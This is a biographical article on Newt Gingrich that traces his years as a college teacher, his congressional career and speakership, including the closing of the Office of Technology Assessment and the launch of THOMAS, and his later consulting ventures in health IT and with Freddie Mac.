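# Newt Gingrich: from history professor and House Speaker to technology commentator

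## College teacher and rising congressman, 1970–1994

Newt Gingrich (born 1943) is an American Republican politician, author and broadcaster. From 1995 to 1999 he was Speaker of the House, presiding over the US House of Representatives and, in practice, leading its majority party. Since 2023 he has commented regularly on artificial intelligence. His remarks attract attention largely because he is a former Speaker who knows from experience how Congress passes or blocks a law, and because he is an ally of President Donald Trump.

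Gingrich became seriously interested in technology around 1970, before he entered Congress, when he was a young college teacher in Georgia. He had little patience for college teaching.

### West Georgia College

Gingrich received a doctorate in European history from Tulane University in 1971, with a dissertation on Belgian education policy in the Congo between 1945 and 1960. He argued that Belgian rule was a model of technocratic government, in which experts work to a plan, and that the plan failed because of limits the experts had not seen. In *Understanding Newt Gingrich*, the political scientist Pitney (1996) remarks that a reader could replace "Belgian colonialism" with "the Great Society", President Lyndon Johnson's social programmes of the 1960s, and have most of a Gingrich speech.

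West Georgia College, in the small town of Carrollton, hired Gingrich in 1970, before he had finished his degree, at $9,700 a year, according to Inside Higher Ed. He had told his thesis adviser that he wanted a post in Georgia to launch a political career, according to a PBS chronology. Within a year he applied to be president of the college and included a paper on its next thirty years, in which he asked whether it could "seriously challenge every single thing we do traditionally". Luzer, a former web editor of the Washington Monthly, quotes an interview in which Mel Steely, a historian who had helped to hire Gingrich, remembered that the bid drew "a chuckle" from administrators. Gingrich did not get the job, and the next year he also failed to become chairman of the history department.

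Little of the work that followed was history. Gingrich coordinated a new environmental studies programme, took students on ecological field trips and taught a course on the future. A 1973 college news release called him "a specialist in futurism". That year he and a colleague set up an Institute for Directed Change and Renewal to sell planning advice to public schools. He asked whether they could keep the proceeds. The college president, Ward Pafford, said no, and the institute soon folded. Outside the Beltway's *More on Newt Gingrich’s Academic Career*, by the political scientist Steven Taylor, quotes a 1975 letter in which Pafford explained Gingrich's transfer from history to geography by saying that his interest in "long-range and broad-range planning for the future" suited geographers better. Taylor thinks most academics would have seen the transfer as a demotion, and Pafford's explanation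 may simply have been polite.

Gingrich left in 1977 without tenure. The usual account is that the college denied it to him, which is plausible but unproven. Inside Higher Ed reports the denial, summarising a Wall Street Journal review of the college's files. Luzer reports it too, but dates the departure to 1978, as does KTVZ's *Newt Gingrich Fast Facts*. The university does not confirm the denial. Academe Blog's *The Perils of President and Professor Newt* (2012) quotes a spokesperson who said that the old personnel records are incomplete and that it is unclear whether Gingrich ever sought tenure. The post's author, John K. Wilson, also wrote a hostile book about Gingrich and had reason to prefer the harsher version, so his caution carries some weight.

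### Three races for Congress

By 1972 Gingrich wanted to run for office, starting with Congress. Steely recalls in KUNC's *In Gingrich's Past, A Lesson On Ambition* (2011) that Gingrich won him over with data showing that the seat was winnable. The incumbent, Jack Flynt, a conservative Democrat and segregationist, had served in the House for twenty years and had almost never faced an opponent. But Atlanta's suburbs were spreading into the district, Georgia's sixth, and the newcomers had no particular loyalty to Flynt.

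Gingrich ran in 1974 as a reformer, and on some issues he was well to Flynt's left. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Newt Gingrich* describes him going door to door to talk about the environment. An Arab oil embargo had pushed up fuel prices, and in a Carrollton speech that October he accused the oil industry of "receiving windfall profits" at the expense of families heating their homes. Lincoln Daily News (2012), which quotes the speech, adds that he was sceptical of plans to deregulate natural gas prices and the airlines. He lost by about 2,770 votes out of some 95,000, a very good result for a Republican in the year of the Watergate scandal.

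Gingrich did slightly worse in the 1976 rematch, losing by about 5,100 votes. Jimmy Carter, a former governor of Georgia, headed the Democratic ticket and took two-thirds of the state's vote. Georgia's branch of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had endorsed Gingrich, according to Hot Air's *Newt's moderate beginnings* (2012); nine years later he denounced the same union as part of a "left-wing alliance".

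Flynt then retired, and in 1978 Gingrich faced a Democratic state senator, Virginia Shapard. This time he campaigned for the Kemp-Roth bill, which proposed a large cut in federal income tax, and his manner was much rougher. Frontline's *The Long March of Newt Gingrich* describes the new strategy as "Raise hell. Raise hell all the time." In June he told a meeting of College Republicans that they were fighting "a war for power". He won by a little over 7,500 votes. It is hard to say how much his new manner helped, since the incumbent had gone and the suburbs had kept growing.

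### Space, computers and the Tofflers

In Washington, Gingrich made his aides read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy, which topped his reading list. The science fiction series is about a scholar who forecasts the fall of a galactic empire and works out how to hasten its recovery. When one aide, Frank Gregorsky, asked what it had to do with balancing the budget, Gingrich replied that he thought in hundred-year steps and wanted his staff to do the same.

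Two futurists, Alvin and Heidi Toffler, had the more lasting influence on Gingrich. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that technology was speeding up social change faster than many people could bear. Gingrich read the book as soon as it came out and travelled to Chicago in 1971 to meet Toffler. *The Third Wave* (1980) divided history into three stages: agriculture, industry, and now a civilisation built on information, in which cable television, satellites and computer networks break up the mass society of the factory age.

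Gingrich concluded from this that if information technology spreads power outwards, large central bureaucracies belong to the industrial stage and have to go, whatever anyone thinks of them. Pitney points out that this argument let him present his principles as historically necessary, not just desirable. Gingrich also liked Toffler's suggestion that politics in a rich society need not be zero-sum, so that new technology could spare politicians some of their hardest trade-offs. He borrowed from Toffler selectively, as a critical column in the Los Angeles Times (1995) complained, but the influence lasted. In *Thirty Years Forward, Thirty Years Back*, Gingrich (2000) wrote that *Future Shock* still played an important part in how he pictured the future.

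In 1981 he co-founded the Congressional Aviation and Space Caucus. As a young congressman he also tried to legislate for the statehood of space colonies. Academe Blog reports that in 1977 a group of donors put $15,000 into a partnership to back his futuristic novel, which never appeared. In 1984 he published *Window of Opportunity: A Blueprint for the Future*, written with Marianne Gingrich and David Drake, with a cover blurb by Alvin Toffler. Publishers Weekly's *Window of Opportunity* (1986) described the book as a plan for an "opportunity society" that rested partly on space exploration and better computers, and predicted that the right would embrace it and the left dismiss it.

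The book is full of predictions with specific dates, and The Space Review's *Reopening the Window of Opportunity* (2012) checked some of them. Gingrich proposed a lunar research base that would open on January 1, 2000 and grow into a colony of at least a hundred people by 2010. He foresaw a second generation of space shuttles in the mid-1990s at a tenth of the cost, then a third by 2020 that would cut the cost tenfold again and open space to tourists. The base was never built, and no second-generation shuttle replaced the first. The chapter on computers was far more accurate. Gingrich expected easy-to-use, networked home computers to give people information instantly, and he described an interactive program to guide citizens through their income tax. The Space Review credits him with foreseeing TurboTax, the tax software that millions of Americans now use.

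The difference between the two chapters probably has more to do with money than insight. The space plans required Congress to restore NASA's budget to its 1965 peak and hold it there until at least 2000, while home computers needed no vote in Congress. His political forecasting was even weaker. Mother Jones' *Your Daily Newt* (2011) reprints a passage in which he expected Soviet labour camps to last "well into our great grandchildren's lives". The Soviet Union collapsed seven years later, which also surprised many professional Soviet-watchers.

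Gingrich, who wanted a moon base, did not oppose all government. In a 1983 House speech he said that his approach could involve "very activist government", and he reminded conservatives that government engineers had built the Panama Canal. Libertarians were uneasy. In 1985 an interviewer from the libertarian magazine Reason asked what would stop his vision from turning into an industrial policy, with officials picking which industries to favour. He answered that government should only set up very large systems and leave the rest decentralised. Ten years later Virginia Postrel, the magazine's editor, was still unpersuaded. She warned that he was always close to believing that planners can design a good society as engineers design a gadget, which was much the same criticism he had made of the Belgians in his dissertation.

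Gingrich was writing about artificial intelligence decades before his AI columns of the 2020s. In his 1995 book, *To Renew America*, he predicted that AI systems and telemedicine would lower the cost of health care. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had trained as a doctor, called this "nonsense on stilts" because advanced medicine keeps people alive into the years when they need the most treatment.

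### From backbencher to whip

None of this gave Gingrich any power. Democrats had controlled the House since 1955, and the majority sets the timetable and chairs every committee. A Republican who wanted influence normally spent years on committee work and traded votes with Democrats for small concessions. Gingrich reasoned that Democrats ignored Republican ideas anyway, so he gave up detailed legislative work and put the time into building a party that could win a majority.

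In 1983, Gingrich founded the Conservative Opportunity Society with a handful of younger House Republicans, including Robert Walker and Connie Mack. A New York Times account cited by Frontline traces the idea to a conversation with former president Richard Nixon. The members met every week to work out ideas and lines of attack. They then used their speaking time on the House floor to address viewers of C-SPAN, the cable channel that broadcasts the proceedings, whereas earlier members had mostly addressed one another. Controversy brought them attention that junior members could not get by other means. The group's name was also part of the plan. Gingrich adapted it from "opportunity state," a phrase liberal Republicans had used in the 1960s, and President Ronald Reagan took up "opportunity society" in his 1984 campaign.

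The group's contempt extended to the Republicans' own leader in the House, the conciliatory Robert Michel. Its members regarded him as something close to a collaborator, according to a Los Angeles Times comment piece of the time, *Even Range Safetyman Bush Can’t Curb Gingrich*.

In May 1988 Gingrich and 77 other members filed an ethics complaint against the Speaker, Jim Wright, the most powerful Democrat in Congress. They alleged that Wright had used a book deal to get around the rules on campaign money and outside income. During the investigation it came out that a partnership of Republican supporters had raised $105,000 to promote Gingrich's own book, *Window of Opportunity*, but this did him little harm. Wright resigned in 1989, and his successor, Tom Foley, asked for a truce (Los Angeles Times, *Foley Becomes House Speaker, Calls for Truce*).

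Gingrich's colleagues had already promoted him before Wright fell. In March 1989 Dick Cheney left the House to become Secretary of Defense, which opened the post of minority whip, the second-ranking Republican, whose job is to round up the party's votes. The other candidate was Edward Madigan of Illinois, whom The Christian Science Monitor's *Whip of a Different Stripe* placed in the "get-along, go-along school" that Gingrich derided. Gingrich won by 87 votes to 85, a result that, according to Time, few of his colleagues would ever have predicted. With so narrow a margin, he owed the job partly to moderates such as Steve Gunderson of Wisconsin, whose support he had sought. He could still appeal to them on their own terms, and that year he told the magazine Ripon Forum that he had once been a state chairman for Nelson Rockefeller, the leading liberal Republican of the 1960s.

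The new post changed how he voted. Pitney calculated Gingrich's average score from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress. It fell from 39.5 percent in 1979–1988, which was high for a Republican, to 7 percent in 1989–1994.

Gingrich also ran GOPAC, a Republican political action committee that trained candidates, and recorded tapes for it, according to Frontline. In 1990 GOPAC sent out a memo titled "Language, a Key Mechanism of Control", with a cover letter signed by Gingrich. The memo contained two lists of words from which candidates could learn to sound like him. GOPAC had drawn up the lists after consulting focus groups with the pollster Frank Luntz. Candidates were to describe Democrats with words like "sick", "radical" and "traitors", and themselves with words like "opportunity", "courage" and "principled".

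Later in 1990 Gingrich broke with President George H. W. Bush, a fellow Republican, over taxes. Bush had promised "no new taxes" in 1988 but then agreed to a deficit-reduction deal with congressional leaders that included tax increases. Gingrich walked out of the televised announcement in the White House Rose Garden and led a revolt of House Republicans that defeated the first version of the package. The government briefly shut down. Michel, playing on Bush's slogan about "a thousand points of light", called it "a thousand points of spite". Yet in December House Republicans re-elected Gingrich as whip without opposition, as the Los Angeles Times' *House GOP Reelects Its Leaders* reported.

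Voters in Georgia were less sure of Gingrich. In November 1990 he kept his seat by 974 votes. Democrats in the state legislature then split his district among three others, and in 1992 he moved to a new one and won the Republican primary by fewer than a thousand votes. A small swing in either year would have put him out of the House before Republicans won a majority there in 1994.

### The Contract with America

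For the 1994 elections, Gingrich and Dick Armey, a Texas congressman and former economics professor, drafted the Contract with America, a campaign document in which Republicans promished House votes on ten bills within the first hundred days if they won. They also promised to make eight changes on the first day to how Congress ran itself. The bills covered policies such as a balanced budget, tax cuts, welfare reform and term limits. Much of the wording came from Reagan's 1985 State of the Union address, in which he had borrowed the language of an opportunity society. Many of the policies came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

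The drafters kept to proposals that polls showed about 60 percent of Americans supporting, so they left out abortion and school prayer, though Gingrich himself argued for prayer in schools. Republicans promised only to hold House votes on the proposals, which a majority there can always do, with no commitment to get them through the Senate or past President Bill Clinton.

On September 27, 1994, 367 Republican candidates signed the Contract with America on the steps of the Capitol. A House election is normally several hundred local contests, but the Contract gave Republicans one national platform. Whether it won them many votes is disputed, because it came only six weeks before the election. On November 8 they gained 54 seats and took the House for the first time in forty years. Michel was retiring, so Gingrich, the second-ranking House Republican, was the obvious choice for Speaker.

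## Speaker of the House, 1995–1999

Gingrich took office as Speaker on January 4, 1995, and the House voted on all ten items of the Contract with America within the promised hundred days. One early law, which Clinton signed on January 23, made members of Congress obey the same civil rights and workplace laws as private businesses. Time magazine named Gingrich its Man of the Year for 1995.

### Running the House

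To move that fast, Gingrich shifted power from the committee chairs to his own office. The new majority limited the chairs' terms so that none could build a base of support separate from the party's. He also gave junior and more ideological members seats on important committees such as Appropriations, which handles government spending. As a result, House Republicans became more uniform, and the committees lost many of their old working customs.

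House Republicans were united enough to pass a budget, but they needed Clinton to sign it. In late 1995 they wanted to slow the growth of spending and commit the president to balancing the budget within seven years. Clinton objected to their plans for education, the environment and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Without a new spending law, most non-essential government offices had to close twice, for 28 days in all.

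Gingrich then hurt his own side by telling reporters that Republicans had sent Clinton a tougher bill partly because Clinton had not discussed the budget with him on a long flight home from Israel and had made him leave the plane by the rear door. NBC found footage of Gingrich walking down the front stairs in Tel Aviv. In 1998 he called these remarks his "single most avoidable mistake".

Gingrich has defended the shutdowns ever since. He argues that they convinced Republican voters that the party was serious, which helped it keep the House in 1996, when voters re-elected a Republican majority for the first time since 1928. That is possible, but the same voters re-elected Clinton. In a 2011 Washington Post article, Gingrich also credited the shutdowns with the balanced-budget deal of 1997. They may have helped persuade Clinton to negotiate, but an unexpectedly strong economy did much to balance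 the budget by raising tax revenue.

The main laws of these years were compromises. Clinton had also promised to reform welfare, but he vetoed two Republican bills before signing a third in August 1996. The new law put time limits on cash aid to poor families, required recipients to work and gave the states more control. The 1997 budget deal combined $152 billion of tax cuts over five years with $115 billion of savings from Medicare and $24 billion to insure children of the working poor. It included a large cut in the tax on capital gains, the profits from selling assets. Some Republicans thought Gingrich had conceded too much.

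### Closing the Office of Technology Assessment

In September 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its own advisory agency on science and technology. The OTA's job was to tell members early what good and harm a technology might do. Congress had created it in 1972 because members disliked depending on the president's officials for technical advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, another of Congress's advisory agencies, quotes the Republican Chuck Mosher, who complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch.

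An OTA study began when a committee chair asked for one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. A small team then usually spent 18 to 24 months on the report, advised by people on different sides of the question. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* estimates that the agency consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year. Its reports laid out several options with their advantages and drawbacks, but recommended none of them. Jack Gibbons, who ran the OTA for 14 years, said that if it had told Congress what to do, "we would have been shot out of the saddle very quickly".

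The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications. A 1983 study by the agency found no scientific basis for screening employees with lie detectors, and five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers. A 1994 OTA report examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used the options in that report to save several hundred million dollars, more than the agency cost in ten years.

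The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a budget of $22 million in 1995, less than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995). The OTA's closing notice (1996) lists 143 full-time staff, while other accounts give about 200. The higher figure probably includes contractors, whom the agency seems to have started counting in 1992.

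Abolishing a whole agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), barely affected the federal budget, but it showed that Republicans meant their promise to cut Congress first. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman who later tried to revive the OTA, joked that the new majority got rid of members' daily ice buckets and then the OTA.

Republicans also complained about the OTA itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of its budget, admitted that it had done a good job but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that the accounting office employed auditors, not scientists, and that the research service was too busy answering members' questions. Later events support Inouye. The accounting office had to build up its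 own technology assessment, starting with a pilot project in 2002, and by 2019 it was planning a science office of 140 analysts, almost exactly the size of the old OTA staff.

The complaint that OTA was too slow was stronger. Robert Walker, Gingrich's old ally from the Conservative Opportunity Society, chaired the House Science Committee in 1995. He recalled in Physics Today's *Legislation to Revive OTA Focuses on Science Advice to Congress* (2001) that an OTA report on energy came out a few months after Congress had passed its energy bill. Gibbons answered, "You can't make wine on Sunday and drink it on Monday", and pointed out that members could ask for interim findings. Still, many supporters of reviving the agency agreed that it had been slow.

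Many Republicans also thought the OTA was biased. They remembered that Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading liberal, had chaired its board in the 1970s and that even a fellow Democrat had accused him of using it for his own ends. They were angrier about a 1984 OTA paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The paper described the chance that the shield would work as "so remote" that national policy should not rest on it. A single contractor had written it without the usual advisory panel, but two fuller OTA studies were also discouraging, so the missing panel does not explain the conclusion. Gingrich said in 2001 that liberals had used the agency "to cover up political ideology with a gloss of science".

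Gingrich added his own argument that the OTA was an unnecessary middleman. He wanted members to talk to scientists directly, perhaps through a network run by the National Academy of Sciences, and suggested "getting Nobel Prize winners in the room". The New Atlantis objected that a member who calls one or two scientists hears only one or two opinions, often in language that needs explaining, and has little way to tell a good adviser from a crank.

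Vic Fazio, a Democrat who tried to save the OTA, calls Gingrich "the chief advocate for its elimination" in The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*. Gingrich told an interviewer in 2001, "I strongly opposed OTA." By law the Speaker appoints the House members of the agency's board, and the Congressional Research Service records that the House formally appointed none in 1995. Senate Republicans were also committed to abolishing the agency, and Connie Mack, another founder of the Conservative Opportunity Society, chaired the Senate subcommittee that controlled its funding.

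The House voted to save the OTA. In June 1995 Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed keeping $15 million of its funding and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. The plan first lost by 213 votes to 214, and Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to a second vote, and the plan passed by 220 to 204, as AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to save the office by 54 to 45, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) from COSSA, an association of social scientists. Negotiators from the two chambers then cut the funding from the final bill.

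George Brown, a Democrat who had chaired the House Science Committee, said that without the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Congress had lost its "defense against the dumb". Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described the loss more precisely in 2006. He argued that the National Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, whereas members of Congress often want a neutral list of choices so that they can decide for themselves. The Academies have also tended to be slower than the OTA was. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA and could reopen it by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

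### Putting Congress online

The day after he became Speaker, Gingrich went to the Library of Congress to launch THOMAS, a free website for the text of bills, named after Thomas Jefferson. He said that if citizens had the same information as lobbyists, power would move "toward the citizens and out of the Beltway", the ring road around Washington. Using the Tofflers' phrase, he called the site the beginning of a "third wave" dialogue on self-government. *Congress on the Internet* (Lamolinara, 1995) also describes him reading aloud a message from the library director at West Georgia College, his former employer, who was glad that students could now "see sausage made".

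The Library of Congress's *Happy Seventeenth Birthday THOMAS!* (2012) confirms that Gingrich led the team that modernised the House's technology after the 1994 election, and that free public access was part of the project. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican physicist from Michigan, did much of the work. A 1993 law had already required the government's printers to put the record of debates online, and Charlie Rose, a Democrat, had arranged for House staff to publish debates and bills free of charge. Gingrich made the project a priority and helped give the public one well-known place to find these records.

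THOMAS handled its millionth transaction after 38 days, according to the Library of Congress's *THOMAS Logs a Quick 1 Million Queries* (1995), and it ran until 2016, when Congress.gov replaced it. Gingrich had also predicted that the site would get Americans talking about ideas instead of personalities and scandals, but that prediction proved wrong in the Washington of 1998.

Gingrich launched THOMAS and helped to close the OTA within nine months. In both cases he wanted information to reach people without experts or journalists in between, though the two decisions may seem at odds. Saving money cannot be the whole explanation, since he used the THOMAS launch to call for a bigger budget for the Library of Congress. Direct access works well for the text of a bill, which any citizen can look up, but less well for a dispute among physicists about missile defence.

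### "Renewing American Civilization" and the reprimand

While in Congress, Gingrich taught a college course called "Renewing American Civilization" from 1993 to 1995, first at Kennesaw State College in Georgia. When the state barred elected officials from teaching at its public colleges, he moved the course to Reinhardt College, a private one. He argued that an "opportunity society" should replace the welfare state, and he counted the spirit of invention among the five "pillars" of American civilization. His lectures reached groups around the country by satellite, cable and videotape.

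The course cost about $1.2 million over three years, and most of the money came from tax-deductible gifts to charitable organisations. American law allows such organisations to educate people but not to support a party or a campaign. In September 1994 Ben Jones, Gingrich's opponent in that year's election, complained to the House ethics committee that the course was really a political project controlled by GOPAC, the Republican committee that Gingrich chaired. Democrats brought 84 ethics charges against him as Speaker, and the House dropped all but this one.

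The investigators found much to support Jones. According to the House Select Committee on Ethics' *In the Matter of Representative Newt Gingrich* (1997), GOPAC was short of money and had adopted the course's message as its own. GOPAC's staff helped develop the course and raise funds for it, and Gingrich intended the viewing groups to recruit people for the Republican Party. He had used tax-deductible money in a similar way for a television project in 1990.

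The committee's own expert concluded that this broke tax law. Gingrich's tax lawyer disagreed because he considered the course educational, but said that he too would have advised against paying for it this way. The committee did not decide the question and settled on a narrower charge, that Gingrich had failed to get legal advice when he had every reason to seek it.

The charge also covered two letters, from December 1994 and March 1995, in which Gingrich and his attorney told the committee that the course was not political and that GOPAC had no part in it. Gingrich later admitted that these statements were untrue but said he had not meant to mislead anyone. The investigators first accused him of submitting information that he "knew or should have known" was inaccurate. They dropped "knew" as part of a settlement, and he admitted the rest in December 1996.

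On January 21, 1997, two weeks after re-electing Gingrich as Speaker, the House voted 395–28 to reprimand him and make him pay $300,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The House had never reprimanded a Speaker before (Associated Press, 2011). Members still disagreed about his intentions. In the debate, the committee's Republican chair, Nancy Johnson, called the evidence inconclusive, while Ben Cardin, its senior Democrat, said that "it stretches credibility" to treat repeated misstatements as innocent mistakes (Congressional Record, 1997).

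In 1999 the Internal Revenue Service cleared the organisations connected with the course. This supports Gingrich on the tax question but has no bearing on the letters. In 2012 he told CNN that his "one mistake" had been to sign a letter written by his lawyers (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Newt Gingrich ethics investigation*, 2012). That account is too generous, because he had also approved the second letter and admitted failing to take legal advice.

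### Revolt and resignation

By the summer of 1997, several leading House Republicans thought that Gingrich's unpopularity was hurting the party. John Boehner and Bill Paxon, two members of his leadership team, planned to have the senior leaders tell Gingrich to resign or face a vote to remove him. The plan failed because the leaders disagreed over who would replace him. Dick Armey, the majority leader, did not want Paxon as Speaker and had his chief of staff warn Gingrich. Gingrich refused to resign and pointed out that if Republicans split, Democrats might be able to elect their leader, Dick Gephardt, as Speaker. Paxon gave up his leadership post within days.

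Gingrich lost the speakership after the 1998 election. Republicans had spent much of the year attacking Clinton over his affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern, and Gingrich's private polls suggested that the scandal would gain them six to thirty seats. Instead they lost five, the worst midterm result in 64 years for a party out of the White House. With his colleagues again ready to revolt, Gingrich announced that he would step down as Speaker, saying that he was "not willing to preside over people who are cannibals". The New York Times called him "an expert in how to seize power, but a novice in holding it". He left Congress on January 3, 1999.

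### The argument over polarisation

Scholars have mostly criticised his methods more harshly than his laws. The Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that Gingrich taught Republicans to treat politics as combat, so that hateful language became normal and the party abandoned the restraint on which democracy depends. Critics often point to the GOPAC word list, which Lilliana Mason of the University of Maryland cites as a breach of social norms that worsened partisan prejudice.

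In a 2011 article in The Journal of Politics, Sean Theriault and David Rohde looked for Gingrich's influence in voting records. They found that almost all of the growth in the gap between the parties in the Senate since the early 1970s came from Republican senators who had first served in the House after 1978, the year Gingrich was first elected. Theriault believes that these members learned their tactics from him. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits other changes among House Republicans in those years, such as the party's growth in the conservative South, so the result is only suggestive.

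Other scholars put more weight on his effectiveness. David Mayhew of Yale, who studies how individual members of Congress shape public life, considers Gingrich about as good an example as anyone is likely to find. David Hopkins of Boston College stresses his electoral strategy. Gingrich sharpened the differences between the parties at a time when most politicians believed that a party wins by moving towards the centre. He also tied local Democrats, especially in the South, to their more liberal national leaders. Hopkins thinks the 1994 election proved Gingrich right. But once voters judged candidates by their national party, moderate Republicans in Democratic-leaning states became easier to beat.

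## Consultant, candidate and broadcaster, 1999–2022

Gingrich was 55 when he left Congress, and he never held elected office again. Over the next decade he built a group of companies and political organisations around his name, which reporters called "Newt Inc." Together they took in more than $110 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Analysis Gingrichs Private Ventures Are Going Bankrupt*, a summary of a Reuters report. By the spring of 2012, several had closed and the biggest earner was bankrupt.

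### Newt Inc.

In 1999 Gingrich set up the Gingrich Group, a consulting firm that advised companies. In 2003 the firm started the Center for Health Transformation, a for-profit think tank whose members paid up to $200,000 a year. The two organisations earned almost $55 million from more than 300 members and clients between 2001 and 2010, according to figures they released after requests from the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, and others.

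American Solutions for Winning the Future, founded in 2007, was a political fundraising group. As a "527 group", named after a section of the tax code, it could accept donations of any size to promote causes. It raised $52 million in four years, including $7 million from the casino owner Sheldon Adelson, and became known for a campaign for offshore oil drilling with the slogan "Drill Here. Drill Now. Pay Less."

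Gingrich Productions, also created in 2007 and headed by Callista Gingrich, made books and films. It made several of the films, on subjects such as religion, energy and Ronald Reagan, jointly with the conservative group Citizens United. The company paid Gingrich more than $2.4 million in 2010 and had about five employees in 2011. Another firm, Gingrich Communications, handled his television work and his speeches, which could bring in $60,000 each.

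These organisations promoted one another. Good Morning America reported that American Solutions paid for charter flights that Gingrich used to promote his production company's films around the country. He promoted the health think tank's ideas in his paid speeches, and the think tank often referred members who wanted more help to the consulting firm. The Associated Press (2010) found that American Solutions had spent nearly all of the $20 million it raised over two years on travel and administration, including at least $2.2 million on private jets and chauffeurs.

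Renewing American Leadership, a charity that Gingrich founded, also paid Gingrich Communications $220,000 over two years. His campaign, Newt 2012, replied that most of the money covered the time of the charity's part-time director, who was on the company's payroll, and that the rest bought books for fundraising. This explanation is legitimate, but it also confirms how closely the charity and the business were tied.

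The arrangement depended on Gingrich. When he entered the presidential race in May 2011, election law required him to leave American Solutions. Its chairman told the Center for Public Integrity that donations fell almost at once and the group closed that summer. Gingrich also gave up his stake in the Gingrich Group, which filed for bankruptcy the following April. CNNMoney's *Gingrich think tank files for bankruptcy* (2012) reported that the firm had less than $100,000 in assets and between $1 million and $10 million in debts. Newt and Callista Gingrich were among the creditors. Courthouse News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that much of his wealth consisted of a $5 million note that the firm owed to Gingrich Productions.

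### Electronic health records

Gingrich made most of his money in health care, where he also did his most practical work on technology. Public Radio Tulsa calls the move from paper to electronic records one of his signature issues. He claimed it would save money and reduce medical errors, and he wanted the government to push doctors and hospitals into making the change.

In 2005 Gingrich and Hillary Clinton, then a Democratic senator, announced the 21st Century Health Information Act, a bill to replace paperwork with confidential electronic networks. It never became law, but Congress included billions of dollars in the 2009 stimulus law to encourage doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. InformationWeek's *Gingrich Health IT Think Tank Goes Bankrupt* describes the Center for Health Transformation as a major promoter of the technology before and after that law. It is hard to say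 how much difference Gingrich made, because Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both wanted electronic records too.

Many of his clients sold the technology he was recommending. The Center for Public Integrity obtained a 2009 list of 91 member companies, which together were paying about $7 million a year. Seventeen "charter members", including Microsoft, paid $200,000 each and supplied nearly half the money. GE Healthcare, Siemens and Allscripts, which made electronic records systems, were also members.

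At a House hearing in March 2006, Gingrich mentioned the think tank's member companies favourably eight times. He said the makers of electronic records should take the lead in setting standards for them, and the three makers he named were all clients. In December 2007 he joined Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, to promote a bill on electronic prescriptions for Medicare patients. At least twenty of the think tank's members had a financial or other interest in the bill. One client, the email encryption company ZixCorp, later called him "instrumental" in winning support for electronic prescribing.

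In January 2004, Gingrich told Republican legislators in Georgia that nine of his clients could save the state nearly $1 billion a year on health care. He admitted that the companies had supplied the numbers and that nobody else had checked them.

Gingrich had been predicting that computers would make health care cheaper since at least 1995, well before these companies paid him, so they probably did not buy that opinion. The fees raise more doubt about which products he praised and who he thought should write the standards. James Thurber, a political scientist at American University, told Wyoming Public Media (2011) that Gingrich loved health reform and had also used it "to make a great deal of money". Julian Zelizer, a historian at Princeton, told the Center for Public Integrity that with such clients "it's hard to disentangle promoting an idea from promoting an interest".

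### The Freddie Mac contract

Gingrich's most politically damaging client was Freddie Mac, a company created by Congress that buys home loans from banks so that they can lend more. Many conservatives blamed it for the financial crisis of 2008. In November 2011, with Gingrich near the top of the Republican presidential polls, Bloomberg News reported that Freddie Mac had paid him at least $1.6 million. The contracts ran from 1999 to early 2008, according to The Fiscal Times' *Freddie Mac Paid Gingrich at least $1.5 Million* (2011), which cited an unnamed person familiar with the hiring. A 2006 contract, later released, set a retainer of $25,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News' *Newt Gingrich's Freddie Mac Contract Released*.

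Michele Bachmann, a congresswoman also running for president, accused Gingrich of taking money "to influence senior Republicans" in favour of Freddie Mac and its sister company, Fannie Mae. She added that she had been fighting the two companies at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newt Gingrich’s Freddie Mac work draws new scrutiny*.

Gingrich answered that he had never lobbied for anyone. Newt 2012's *Fact Sheet* (2011) stated that he had decided when he left office not to lobby, and that all his firm's clients knew this. It added that he now wanted to break up Freddie Mac and end its government guarantees. In a debate he said he had warned the company that its lending practices were "insane". HousingWire's *Gingrich said to be paid $1.6M by Freddie Mac* reported that former Freddie Mac executives who had worked with him disputed this.

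Whether he lobbied depends on the definition. Under federal law, people must register as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Holan (2011), in *Newt Gingrich said he never lobbied for Freddie Mac ‘under any circumstance’*, explained that a "strategic adviser" can tell a client which politicians to meet and what to say to them, or coach the client's registered lobbyists, without having to register. She rated his denial "Half True".

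Nobody produced evidence that Gingrich had personally asked a member of Congress to help Freddie Mac, and the company's chief lobbyist, Mitchell Delk, said that Gingrich had only given advice. But Gingrich's own campaign said that part of the advice was about how to "reach out to more conservatives", and his influence as a former Republican Speaker made him valuable for that. Critics objected to this kind of paid influence, whether or not it counted as lobbying.

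### Science and defence

Gingrich also kept up an interest in military technology, mostly through advisory and teaching posts. His first such post was on the Hart–Rudman Commission, which the Defense Department set up in 1998 to review national security for the next quarter-century. The commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, is best known for warning of terrorist attacks on American soil and proposing a homeland security agency months before September 11, 2001.

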